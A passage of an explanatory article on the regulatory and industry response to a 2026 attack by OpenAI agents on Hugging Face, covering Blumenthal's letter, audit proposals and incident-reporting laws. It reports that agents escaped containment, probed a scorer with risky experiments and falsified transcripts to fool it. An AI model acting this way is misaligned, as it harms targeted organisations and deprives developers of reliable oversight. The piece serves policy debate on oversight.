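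Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days after OpenAI's announcement and found four incidents, which may be the clearest case of another company acting on the warning. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later but left out the exact prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

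### Proposals for oversight in the United States

In an official letter citing the attack, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, explain the limits on the outside investigation, and reply by 24 September. He also argued for mandatory independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams.

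Blumenthal's letter makes an important error in saying that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that volunteered were running risky experiments to learn about the scorer, and that agents made little effort to evade people. The case for audits doesn't depend on the decoy claim, because OpenAI missed the swarm even though it was barely hiding.

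Altman has said that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense" and that he is open to mandatory testing of models before release. Testing before release would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. A rule to prevent a similar attack would have to cover what companies do with models internally. Altman told reporters that Hugging Face had "not really" come up in his meetings in Congress.

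### Reporting laws and internal tests

Existing laws only partly cover attacks that begin inside a company. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption might cover the internal research model, but it is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it powered some of the attacking agents. Even if the exemption does not apply, the July attack may not qualify as a serious incident, which the act defines mainly by grave harm, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

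California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies whether or not a model is for sale. It generally gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified transcripts to fool a scorer that they thought OpenAI was using. Lawyers could disagree about whether this showed a materially greater risk.

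A 15-day deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role the day after making the connection. It could have mattered more for incidents that OpenAI did not announce, such as the German wiki case, though neither law clearly required the company to report it. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".
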